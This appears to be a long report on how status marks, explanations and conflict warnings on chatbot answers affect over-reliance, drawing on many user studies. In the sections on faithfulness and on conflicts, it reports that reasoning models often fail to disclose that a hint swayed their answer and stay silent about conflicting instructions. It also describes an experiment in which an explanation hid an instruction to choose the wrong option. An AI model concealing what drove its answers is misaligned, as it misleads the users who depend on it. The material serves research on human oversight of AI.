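Kim and colleagues gave each participant eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. A fictional chatbot answered each one and was right half the time. Some responses contained only the answer. Others added an explanation, three links to real and relevant sources, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot.

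| Response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by 5. Sources increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

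These results support the claim that explanations increase over-reliance, but they don't show that people are better off without explanations. If the same rates applied to a chatbot that was right nine times in ten, explanations would lead people to accept about 20 more right answers and one more wrong one for every 200 answers. Explanations would then help overall unless accepting a wrong answer did more than about 20 times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, which could well be the case with a drug dose.

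An explanation can also expose a mistake. One response in the experiment said that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself like this, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Readers given only a "yes" would not have seen the contradiction. Newer models may contradict themselves less often.

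In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people working on tasks with census and student data also followed an AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of reasoning. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. The model's answer was right for four of the eight. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each group of 25 saw one of five versions:

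| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace (the text the model wrote before answering) | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The figures only partly support the researchers' conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They also made as many correct judgements as people who saw arguments for and against. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but of right answers by 14.

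The researchers' main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest (47%) in the group that saw only the answer and lowest (41%) in the group that saw both sides. They attribute the 47% to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same limitation. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

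Seeing the reasoning seemed to help people who did not already know the answer. Among those who thought they might solve the problem given more time, 47% of judgements were correct with the answer alone and 62% with the full reasoning trace. Among those who could not solve it, the figures were 47% and 59%. The trace seemed to make people less accurate when they said they already knew the answer, with 80% correct with the answer alone and 64% with the trace. These groups were small, but people who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer.

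Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Confusing reasoning can therefore work as a warning, and people would lose that warning if a mark replaced the reasoning.

### Do people read the reasoning?

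Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants judged 15 students, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI system that was right about 11 of them. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction, although they had passed an ordinary attention test.

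This was a severe test because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right option and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people took almost twice as long to decide. They seem to read more carefully when something surprises them, so they may not look closely enough to catch their own mistake when the AI repeats it.

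People who read quickly did not make worse decisions. Accuracy was 75% for decisions made in under two seconds and 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on hard cases. Overall, accuracy rose from 66% to 72% after people saw the AI's suggestion. But these figures include a group that saw no explanations, so the suggestions alone could explain the gain.

Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found reasoning traces long, repetitive and hard to follow, especially where the model corrected itself. Some looked first at the plan, others at key assumptions or signs of trouble in the model's reasoning. One wanted a tool that "reviews each step and flags possible errors". Such a tool would put status marks on the steps so people could find the doubtful part without reading everything.

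### Is it the model's own reasoning?

Researchers call displayed reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what led the model to its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion about the right answer. If the hint changed a model's answer, faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint.

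The models acknowledged the hint in 40% to 90% of these cases, depending on the model. The rate was 54% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. An earlier test, which Young cites, found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The figures depend on the scoring method. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 13 points apart.

The final answer often reveals less than the reasoning trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. In 55% of them, the trace mentioned the hint but the answer did not. The researchers found these mentions by searching for keywords, so some may not have been admissions that the hint mattered. Still, a company that hides the trace and shows only a tidy explanation may be removing the more revealing text. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI,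 Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries instead of full traces.

Many people assume that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people thought ChatGPT's responses described this process somewhat faithfully. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

How much unfaithful reasoning matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose someone asks, "The starting dose of labetalol is 500 mg, isn't it?" and the chatbot agrees. The explanation may not show that the model agreed because of how the question was worded, so the reader can't use it to rule that out. But a reader can check a calculation or a quotation without knowing how the model produced it. Unfaithful reasoning is therefore a good reason not to label an explanation "How I reached this answer", but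 a weaker reason to remove the explanation.

### What a reader can do with the steps

Suppose a patient has a prescription for 100 mg of labetalol twice a day and a box of 200 mg tablets. A chatbot tells the patient to take two tablets each time, which is four times the prescribed dose. One version of the product shows the calculation:

1. The prescribed dose is 100 mg.
2. Each tablet contains 200 mg.
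3. 200 ÷ 100 = 2.
4. Take two tablets, twice a day.

Another version shows only the answer and a warning triangle.

| What the patient wants to do | With the steps | With only the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a problem | Has to read the steps | Can see the triangle at a glance |
| Find the mistake | Step 3 divides the wrong way round | Has nothing to inspect |
| Correct it | 100 ÷ 200 gives half a tablet | Has to start again or ask a pharmacist |
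| Contest the answer | Can point to step 3 | Can say only that the answer may be wrong |
| Check the facts | Can compare steps 1 and 2 with the prescription and the box | Has to guess which facts the chatbot used |
| Learn for next time | Can see how dose and tablet strength fit together | Learns only that this answer is doubtful |

Patients who are in a hurry or find arithmetic difficult might accept the neat calculation, so the warning triangle would be safer for them. But those who read the steps can find the mistake even if the product wrongly puts a check mark on the answer. The safest version would show the steps with a warning beside step 3.

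Some mistakes don't show in the steps. If step 2 wrongly said that each tablet contained 50 mg, the arithmetic would still be correct, and the patient would have to look at the box to find the error. If nobody had told the chatbot that a doctor had changed the dose that morning, every step could look right. A warning might help in such cases, but only if the measurement behind it could detect the problem.

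Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how well people find mistakes in an AI's reasoning. GPT-5 solved short problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, and the researchers planted one error in some of the solutions. They showed 50 people at a university the reasoning in six formats and asked them to pick the faulty step or say there was none.

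| Format | Located the planted error | Saw an error in correct reasoning | Chose it as their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Reasoning behind the most common of several answers | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan followed by a solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
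| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain steps worked best on both measures. Users preferred a plan followed by a solution, but that format was worse than the direct answer at helping them locate errors, and it led to more false alarms. As with confidence displays, users' preferences poorly predicted which format worked best.

The experiment suggests that people can find errors in short, plain reasoning when asked to look for them, but not that they would do so in everyday use. The solutions averaged only about four steps. Each participant checked each format once, so every percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgements. The result for direct answers is especially hard to interpret because those answers contain little reasoning in which to locate an error.

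Seeing the reasoning might also teach people how to check answers. Participants who used the interactive display described in *ReTrace* (2025) said it helped them see the logic of the steps and how the steps fitted together. *ReTrace* suggests that such displays could help people build good habits. The participants' comments were impressions, and the results by Lim and colleagues are a reason to test such a display on real errors before adopting it.

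### Evidence beside the answer

Reasoning is easier to check when it points to evidence the reader can see. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess a fact-checking AI system. Participants saw its verdicts on eight claims, one of which was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. Each verdict came with a percentage for the AI's certainty and two boxes that opened to show the documents it had used. Participants could accept the verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

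One group saw only the AI's verdict and certainty. A second saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Both kinds of explanation quoted the documents.

| Explanation | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

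The explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted right or wrong verdicts. This differs from Kim and colleagues' result, perhaps because the evidence was on the same page and the explanations referred to it directly. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more often than anything else.

The group without an explanation still had a verdict, a certainty level and the evidence, which is close to a status mark with sources attached. They did about as well as people who also had an explanation. A product may lose little by replacing an explanation with a mark if it keeps the evidence easy to access.

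The percentage did not help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, because the researchers had balanced high and low certainty across both. People still accepted 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. They probably used the evidence to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but everyone could see it, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it.

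Explanations that cite evidence can also help experts. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

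Confidence scores were less useful. Teams rarely relied on them when changing an answer, and were right only 52% of the time when they did. On one question, one AI system matched the team's answer with 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player trusted the second system's citation more because it came from the text of the question, and the team switched to that system's answer, which was correct.

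This doesn't mean explanations are always better than scores. Different people built the 16 AI systems, mostly with models that are now old, and a score of 90% could mean different things in different systems. The researchers also didn't vary the explanations, so those that cited clues may have come with easier questions or better answers.

Quotations can also make a bad explanation look good. In the same study, players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question. The best signs of a correct answer were that its explanation was coherent and showed an understanding of the question. Only grounding in evidence was among the best predictors of both players' choices and correct answers. A designer should therefore check that a quotation supports the answer before putting it beside a mark.

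### A mark that opens into detail

A product could show a mark first and let people open it to see the reasoning or evidence. This keeps the screen simple, but the added detail only helps people who open it.

How often people check sources varies widely across studies. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened none. In Kim and colleagues' study, people clicked on at least one source for 26% of the responses that had web links, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any. In Ding and colleagues' study, people checked citations on fewer than 10% of answers.

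Convenience probably explains part of the difference, since the fact-checkers could open a document without leaving the page. Their task also centered on judging the AI, and the researchers had redesigned it during pilot tests to make people think about whether to rely on the system. Someone who quickly asks a chatbot about a tablet may behave more like the participants who ignored the links.

None of these experiments tested a check mark that opens into detail. Fact-checkers who had an explanation opened fewer documents than those without one, and people who trusted the AI more used the evidence less. If a check mark increases trust, it may also discourage people from opening the detail that would show them when the check mark is wrong.

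Suppose 100 patients receive the wrong calculation for their labetalol tablets, with the steps hidden behind a mark. If 64 open the steps and nine in ten of those notice the mistake, about 58 will catch it. If 26 open them, about 23 will. These figures may be optimistic, because in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who clicked on a source still agreed with 63% of wrong answers, compared with 76% among those who had sources but didn't click.

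For a drug dose, showing the short calculation and the source of each figure without a click is safer, whatever mark the answer has. For less serious questions, a product could hide these details when the answer has a check mark but open them automatically when it has a warning, since that is when people most need to know what to check. The full reasoning trace can stay behind a click for both kinds of question, since few people will want to read it.

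### Showing explanations only when trust is low

Another compromise is to adjust the explanation to how much the person trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with members of the public who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed simulated patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and confidence score, and could change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

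Doctors' trust in the AI affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its suggestion when trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Both changes led to better decisions. In a test with a real language model, people with low trust who initially disagreed with the AI rejected 44% of its correct suggestions, down from 65% without explanations. People with high trust accepted 42% of its wrong suggestions, down from 56%. Each group had only 30 people, so these figures are rough.

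Showing the same kind of explanation every time was less effective. Doctors who always saw supporting reasons made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance among people with high trust, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust.

The method would be hard to use in a chatbot, because it requires a measure of each person's trust, which the product wouldn't have. The researchers tried to predict trust from earlier interactions, such as how often the AI had recently been right. None of their methods scored above about 0.5 for detecting high or low trust, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A chatbot could ask people to rate their trust after every answer, but most would soon tire of it. Chatbot users would also seldom learn whether an answer was right, whereas the study's participants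 were told after every problem.

Low trust can also be justified. If a chatbot often gets drug doses wrong, a patient is right to doubt it and doesn't need more arguments in its favour. In this study, the AI was right 64% to 71% of the time, roughly as accurate as the participants were on their own, so rejecting its advice was often a mistake. With a worse system, the same supporting explanations could lead people to drop sensible doubts.

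A product could instead base the choice on its own confidence score. The warning on a low-scoring answer could open to show why the answer might be wrong, and the check mark on a high-scoring answer could open to show the evidence for it. Srinivasan and Thomason did not test this version, and it would fail whenever a wrong answer received a high score.

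## Marking conflict and handling unmarked answers

A product can show a conflict mark when it finds that an answer disagrees with its sources, other models or the user's instructions. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey of research on conflicting information, groups conflicts by origin: texts on the web, people who label data differently, and interactions with models. Someone reading an answer needs to know what to do next, so grouping conflicts by the reader's next step is more useful.

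| What the mark reports | Example | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sources disagree | One linked page gives a starting dose of 100 mg, another 500 mg | Compare who wrote the pages and when, or ask a pharmacist |
| The answer departs from its source | The page gives 100 mg, the answer 500 mg | Open the page and check its figure |
| Models disagree | One model answers 100 mg, another 200 mg | Look for a reliable source, since a majority of models can be wrong |
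| The answer contradicts itself | "100 mg twice a day, 400 mg a day in total" | Use neither figure until it is clear which is wrong |
| Instructions can't all be followed | The leaflet must list every side effect and fit on a small card | Decide which instruction matters more |

A single warning triangle doesn't show which kind of conflict has occurred, and the right response to one kind can be wrong for another. Suppose a triangle appears beside a dose of labetalol, and the reader opens the first linked page and uses its figure. That works if the answer miscopied a reliable page. If two pages disagree, the reader may have opened the one with the typing error. If the conflict is only about the length of the leaflet, the reader may reject a correct dose. A few words, such as "sources disagree: 100 mg or 500 mg", would prevent these mistakes.

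The software also has to filter out conflicts that aren't worth reporting. If it flags every disagreement between an official drug label and an anonymous forum post, it will produce many false warnings.

### Conflicts that models don't mention

A designer can't rely on a model to mention conflicting instructions in its answer. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave language models two incompatible personas to follow at once. When the models were asked directly whether the personas were compatible, 33% of responses said they were incompatible and another 63% mentioned some tension. When the models carried out ordinary tasks with the same personas, only 7% of responses said the personas were incompatible, another 43% mentioned some tension, and half mentioned no problem.

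Every model acknowledged the conflict more often in direct checks than while answering, but the size of the gap varied. Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged it in nearly all the direct checks but rarely while answering. Gemini Flash-Lite was more likely than the others to mention the conflict unprompted.

A product could ask the model about conflicts in a separate step and have the software set the mark based on the reply. The designer would first have to test the question on compatible instructions, because a model that reports conflicts everywhere would cause every answer to be marked.

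### How people respond to displayed conflict

Researchers have rarely tested conflict marks on users, and the nearest experiments mostly used words or colours instead of icons. The most direct experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), had 240 people in Germany and Austria judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model assessed each car from the photos alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half the participants also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

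| Separate verdicts | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden | 71% | 38% |
| Agreed and shown | 80% | 25% |
| Disagreed, but hidden | 69% | 46% |
| Disagreed and shown | 69% | 47% |

Seeing the verdicts agree made people accept more advice, right or wrong, but seeing them disagree changed almost nothing. Half the participants also saw explanations, but when the verdicts were shown separately, each explanation supported only its own verdict, so none explained why the photos and the specifications led to different verdicts.

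In this experiment, disagreement had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so people lost nothing by ignoring it. They also never learned the correct answers, so they couldn't find out what disagreement meant. The result therefore doesn't prove that people ignore useful conflict marks. The result for agreement is more worrying, because participants treated it as confirmation when it was not. Both verdicts came from the same model and could share its errors. A check mark that means "two models agree" carries the same risk unless the designer has measured how often agreeing answers are right.

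Other experiments did find that people respond to disagreement. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work by Lu and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI system when a second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not it was right. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed-daters would want to meet again. Participants received advice from one, three or five simulated AI advisors, each right 70% of the time. When the advisors largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while a wide split confused people. A mark reading "models disagree" would hide the difference between one dissenter and an even split, so the product should show how many models are on each side.

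Marking unsupported claims can lower people's trust in a model without changing how they use its answers. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an answer about scientific papers into separate claims and shows which ones the papers don't support and which of the papers' own claims the answer leaves out. In the study, 26 researchers edited text written by a language model, once with this interface and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the model less with the new interface but did not change its text significantly more. They were short of time and found the screen cluttered. The amount of editing is a rough measure of reliance, since changing one number can fix a serious error, but the result is a reason to keep conflict marks few and easy to act on.

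An answer can also conflict with the user's own judgement. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much money to give another player, predicted how much that player had given them, and rated their confidence. The researchers then showed each participant an estimate labelled as AI advice, deliberately set above or below the participant's prediction, and asked for a final prediction.

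Participants were less confident after receiving the advice, and confidence fell further among those who rejected it than among those who accepted it. So a person can keep an answer while becoming less sure of it. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Relying more on advice when unsure is sensible if the advice is informative, but in this experiment it wasn't.

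A chatbot seldom knows what a user already believes, so it could rarely mark this kind of conflict. But the experiment is relevant to the other kinds, because a conflict mark might unsettle people who are right without helping those who are wrong.

### What an unmarked answer conveys

Marking some parts of an answer affects how people treat the rest. *Semantic Commit* (2025) describes early tests, with five people and then four others, of an interface for updating what an AI system remembers. The interface coloured the cards where it found a conflict. The colours sometimes drew users' attention entirely away from the uncoloured cards, where the software could have missed something. All the users preferred a version that flagged too much to one that flagged too little. Nine people are too few to show how common the problem is, but experiments on news headlines have measured something similar.

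In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no tags, and the other saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group without tags rated the accuracy of false headlines 0.220 on average. The other group rated tagged false headlines 0.187 and untagged ones 0.229. The researchers call the increase from 0.220 to 0.229 the implied truth effect, in which a warning on some items makes the others look more accurate.

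The increase was tiny, but about a third as large as the effect of the warning. A second experiment, with 1,568 people who shared political content on social media, used a much more obvious tag, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. A third group also saw "TRUE" on some headlines. The table shows how often people would consider sharing each kind of headline.

| Headline | No tags | Only "FALSE" tags | "FALSE" and "TRUE" tags |
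|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a tag | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a tag | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, without a tag | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, with a tag | – | – | 46.0% |

When the only tags were "FALSE" tags, people became more willing to share untagged false headlines. Adding "TRUE" tags slightly reversed this effect. In their explanations, 38% of people thought that fact-checkers had verified the untagged headlines when only false headlines had tags, compared with 16% when true headlines had tags too.

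These people were not simply being careless. If a share *r* of items is right, and a share *c* of the wrong ones gets a warning, then among unmarked items the share that is right is:

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*))

This assumes that correct items never get a warning. In the second experiment *r* was 0.5 and *c* was 0.75, so 80% of the unmarked headlines were true, compared with 50% of all headlines. People had good reason to trust unmarked headlines more, and the harm came from the four false ones among them. Once most true headlines were marked as well, only half of the unmarked ones were true, so the absence of a mark no longer helped people judge a headline.

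The harm grows when warnings cover few of the errors. Based on the sharing figures, "FALSE" tags would reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if they covered more than about a third of them. With less coverage, increased sharing of untagged false headlines would outweigh reduced sharing of tagged ones. Pennycook and colleagues add that the implied truth effect may be smaller when people believe most items haven't been checked.

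The effect does not always appear. In another large experiment, "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags did not change the perceived accuracy of unlabelled headlines. There is stronger evidence that warnings work on the items they cover. *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023) reviews the research and concludes that labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combines 21 experiments with 14,133 people. Those experiments labelled a high proportion of the false posts, so they don't show what happens when most errors go unlabelled.

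Nobody seems to have measured the implied truth effect on individual claims within an AI answer. The effect could be stronger there because the same product writes and marks the claims, so readers may assume it checked all of them. People are also less watchful when an alarm system gives no warning.

### An early test with AI answers

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) is sometimes taken as evidence that warnings help people spot AI errors without making them doubt correct answers. The researchers had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, write correct answers to general questions, then versions with minor or major fabrications. In one answer, the minor version changed "white" to a "pale violet hue" and the major version changed it to "a brilliant shade of neon green". The researchers showed 419 people a mix of answers and asked them to rate their accuracy from 1 to 5.

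| Answer | Rating without warning | Rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of fabricated answers but not those of genuine ones. People who saw the warning recognised only 32% of minor fabrications and 57% of major ones, compared with 25% and 48% without it. They were no less likely to "like" or share fabricated answers.

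The result doesn't contradict the implied truth effect. Everyone in the warning group saw the same caution on every answer, so no answer could gain credibility from lacking one. Since the caution appeared on right and wrong answers alike, people must have identified the wrong ones from their own knowledge or from something odd in the text. Most readers would have neither to help them spot a wrong dose of labetalol.

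### Two states or three

Suppose a chatbot's answer about labetalol makes ten claims, and there is time to check six of them against a reliable source. Five pass and one fails. If the product shows only warnings, the reader sees one warning and can't tell the five claims that passed from the four that weren't checked.

| What the software did | Claims | Two states | Three states |
|---|---|---|---|
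| Checked, and the claim passed | 5 | No mark | Check mark |
| Checked, and the claim failed | 1 | Warning | Warning |
| Did not check | 4 | No mark | "Not checked" |

If claims that pass the check are wrong 4% of the time and unchecked claims are wrong 20% of the time, the nine unmarked claims contain one error on average, most likely among the four that the software didn't check. A reader who thinks the software checked all ten claims would expect only 0.36 errors among those nine.

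The third state also saves work. Suppose accepting an error is as bad as having to look up ten claims, and looking up a claim always reveals any error in it. The claim with the warning needs to be looked up either way, so the totals here leave it out. With two states, a reader who knows the averages does best to look up all nine unmarked claims. With three states, the reader can look up the four unchecked claims and accept the five that passed. Accepting those five carries an expected loss equivalent to two lookups, which brings the total to six.

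A blank could mean "not checked" if every claim that passes gets a check mark. Pennycook and colleagues used this design and told participants what a blank meant, yet 16% still thought fact-checkers had verified the untagged headlines. A visible "not checked" label would probably mislead fewer people, although it needs its own comprehension test. To limit clutter, the product could put "6 of 10 claims checked" above the answer and mark the other four with a small grey symbol.

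The third state might also make a patient doubt a correct but unchecked statement about side effects. In the headline experiment, people were less willing to share true headlines without a tag when other true headlines had one. The product should therefore check the most important claims first, beginning with the dose. If it checks only the easy ones, the four left unchecked may have a higher error rate than the model's average.

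When a search finds nothing about a claim, that claim belongs with the unchecked ones. If the product marks it with a warning, as Gemini once did with its orange highlight, readers can't tell whether the search found contradicting sources or found nothing.

### Giving people a way to check

A "not checked" label helps only people who then look the claim up or decide not to use it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested several ways of prompting people to check, including an icon. The 477 participants were told they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each sent it a question from a prepared list and got a wrong answer, written in a more conversational style for some participants than for others. A Penn State news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), gives one example, the claim that ginger can be more effective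 than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a button they had to click to verify the answer before going on, or an optional verification button. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, which showed them whether evidence supported the answer. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked.

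People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so the optional button may have less effect than it appears to. The required button avoids this problem, but people might soon click through it without reading if it appeared on every answer. Every answer in the experiment was wrong, so a fall in trust was always an improvement. The experiment didn't test whether the buttons would also help people accept right answers.

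Participants found the wrong answers more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. *The Decision to Verify* similarly reports that warmth made people agree with incorrect answers more often. It also found that some people always check a chatbot's answers and others never do, even when they have the tools. A product shouldn't rely on users to check a drug dose, since they may never do it. It could check the dose before showing it or, if it can't, withhold the dose and direct the patient to a pharmacist. For less serious claims, the "not checked" label could be a button that starts the check, with a check mark or a warning replacing it when the result comes back.

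## Testing whether the mark improves reliance

Even if a mark is based on a sound measurement and people understand it, it may not improve their decisions. To find out whether it does, a team has to compare people who see the mark with people who see the same answers without it.

### Setting up the test

Suppose a team wants to test a check mark and a warning triangle on a chatbot's answers about medicines. For each question, a participant goes through three steps:

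1. Answer the question alone.
2. See the chatbot's answer, with or without a mark.
3. Answer the question again.

Having people answer before they see the chatbot's advice lets the team distinguish those who follow the chatbot from those who already agreed with it. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, reliance means that people adjust what they do after getting advice, so the team needs to know what they would have done without it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer first.

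A drawback of this design is that answering first makes people think about a question they might otherwise have left to the AI, as *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) points out. People probably over-rely more in daily life than in such a test. The team can add a group that sees the chatbot's answer straight away and compare the two groups' final answers.

The questions should include right and wrong advice, and each kind should sometimes have a check mark and sometimes a warning. Without false reassurances and false warnings, the team would learn only how people respond to a perfect mark. The test also needs a group that sees no marks, which the logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues lacked. It would also be useful to show another group the same marks in random order. If that group does as well as the group with real marks, the marks are only making people more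 careful.

False marks may be rare in the product, so the team may have to show them more often in the test and then correct for this. Suppose people follow the advice at these rates:

| | With a check mark | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong advice | 70% | 25% |

A check mark that would help in a real product can look useless in a test where half of the marks are false. Suppose people in the test follow 90% of right advice when it has a check mark and 50% when it doesn't, and follow 70% of wrong advice with a mark and 25% without. Overall, they follow 70% of right advice and 47.5% of wrong advice, which looks no better than a group without marks that follows 80% and 50%. If the real product puts a check mark on 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, people would follow 86% of right advice (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%) and 38.5% of wrong advice (0.3 × 70%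 + 0.7 × 25%), so the mark would help. This calculation assumes that people respond to each mark as they would in the product. They might not if the test told them after each question whether the mark was right, because they would soon learn to distrust it.

Participants should earn money for accuracy, since they have nothing else at stake. Bo and colleagues paid for right answers both before and after the advice, and they suspect that some people gave two different answers to improve their chances of winning something. Paying for only one of the two answers, picked at random, would remove that temptation. A team using questions about drug doses could also deduct more for a dangerous answer than it pays for a right one.

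### Measuring reliance

The team can calculate three measures from the questions on which a person's first answer differs from the advice:

- **Share of right advice followed:** of the times the advice was right, how often the person switched to it.
- **Share of wrong advice resisted:** of the times the advice was wrong, how often the person did not switch to it.
- **Ratio of right to wrong advice followed:** the share of right advice followed, divided by the share of wrong advice followed.

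Researchers call the two shares relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Raees and Papangelis trace them to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues. Bo and colleagues call the ratio the appropriate reliance ratio, where a value of 1 means people follow wrong advice as readily as right advice.

Here are three possible results:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice resisted | Ratio |
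|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 80% | 50% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Mark A | 64% | 40% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Mark B | 78% | 30% | 70% | 2.6 |

With mark A, people followed less of the wrong advice, but they also followed less of the right advice, by the same proportion, so they got no better at telling the two apart. If the team reported only over-reliance, it would miss this and mark A would look like a success. With mark B, people rejected much more of the wrong advice and still followed almost as much of the right advice.

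Whether mark A helps depends on how often the advice is right when people disagree with it. If the advice is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, people make 71 good choices without a mark, 63 with mark A and 76 with mark B. If it is right in 30, they make 59, 61 and 72 good choices, respectively. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model, in which a general tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

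The ratio can also mislead. Someone who follows 50% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice has a ratio of 2.5, compared with 1.6 for the group without a mark. But *d′*, the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, is 0.84 in both cases, so the person is only more cautious. With mark B, *d′* is 1.30, but with mark A it is 0.61, so people's judgement may have got slightly worse. A team should therefore report the two shares, *d′* and the ratio together.

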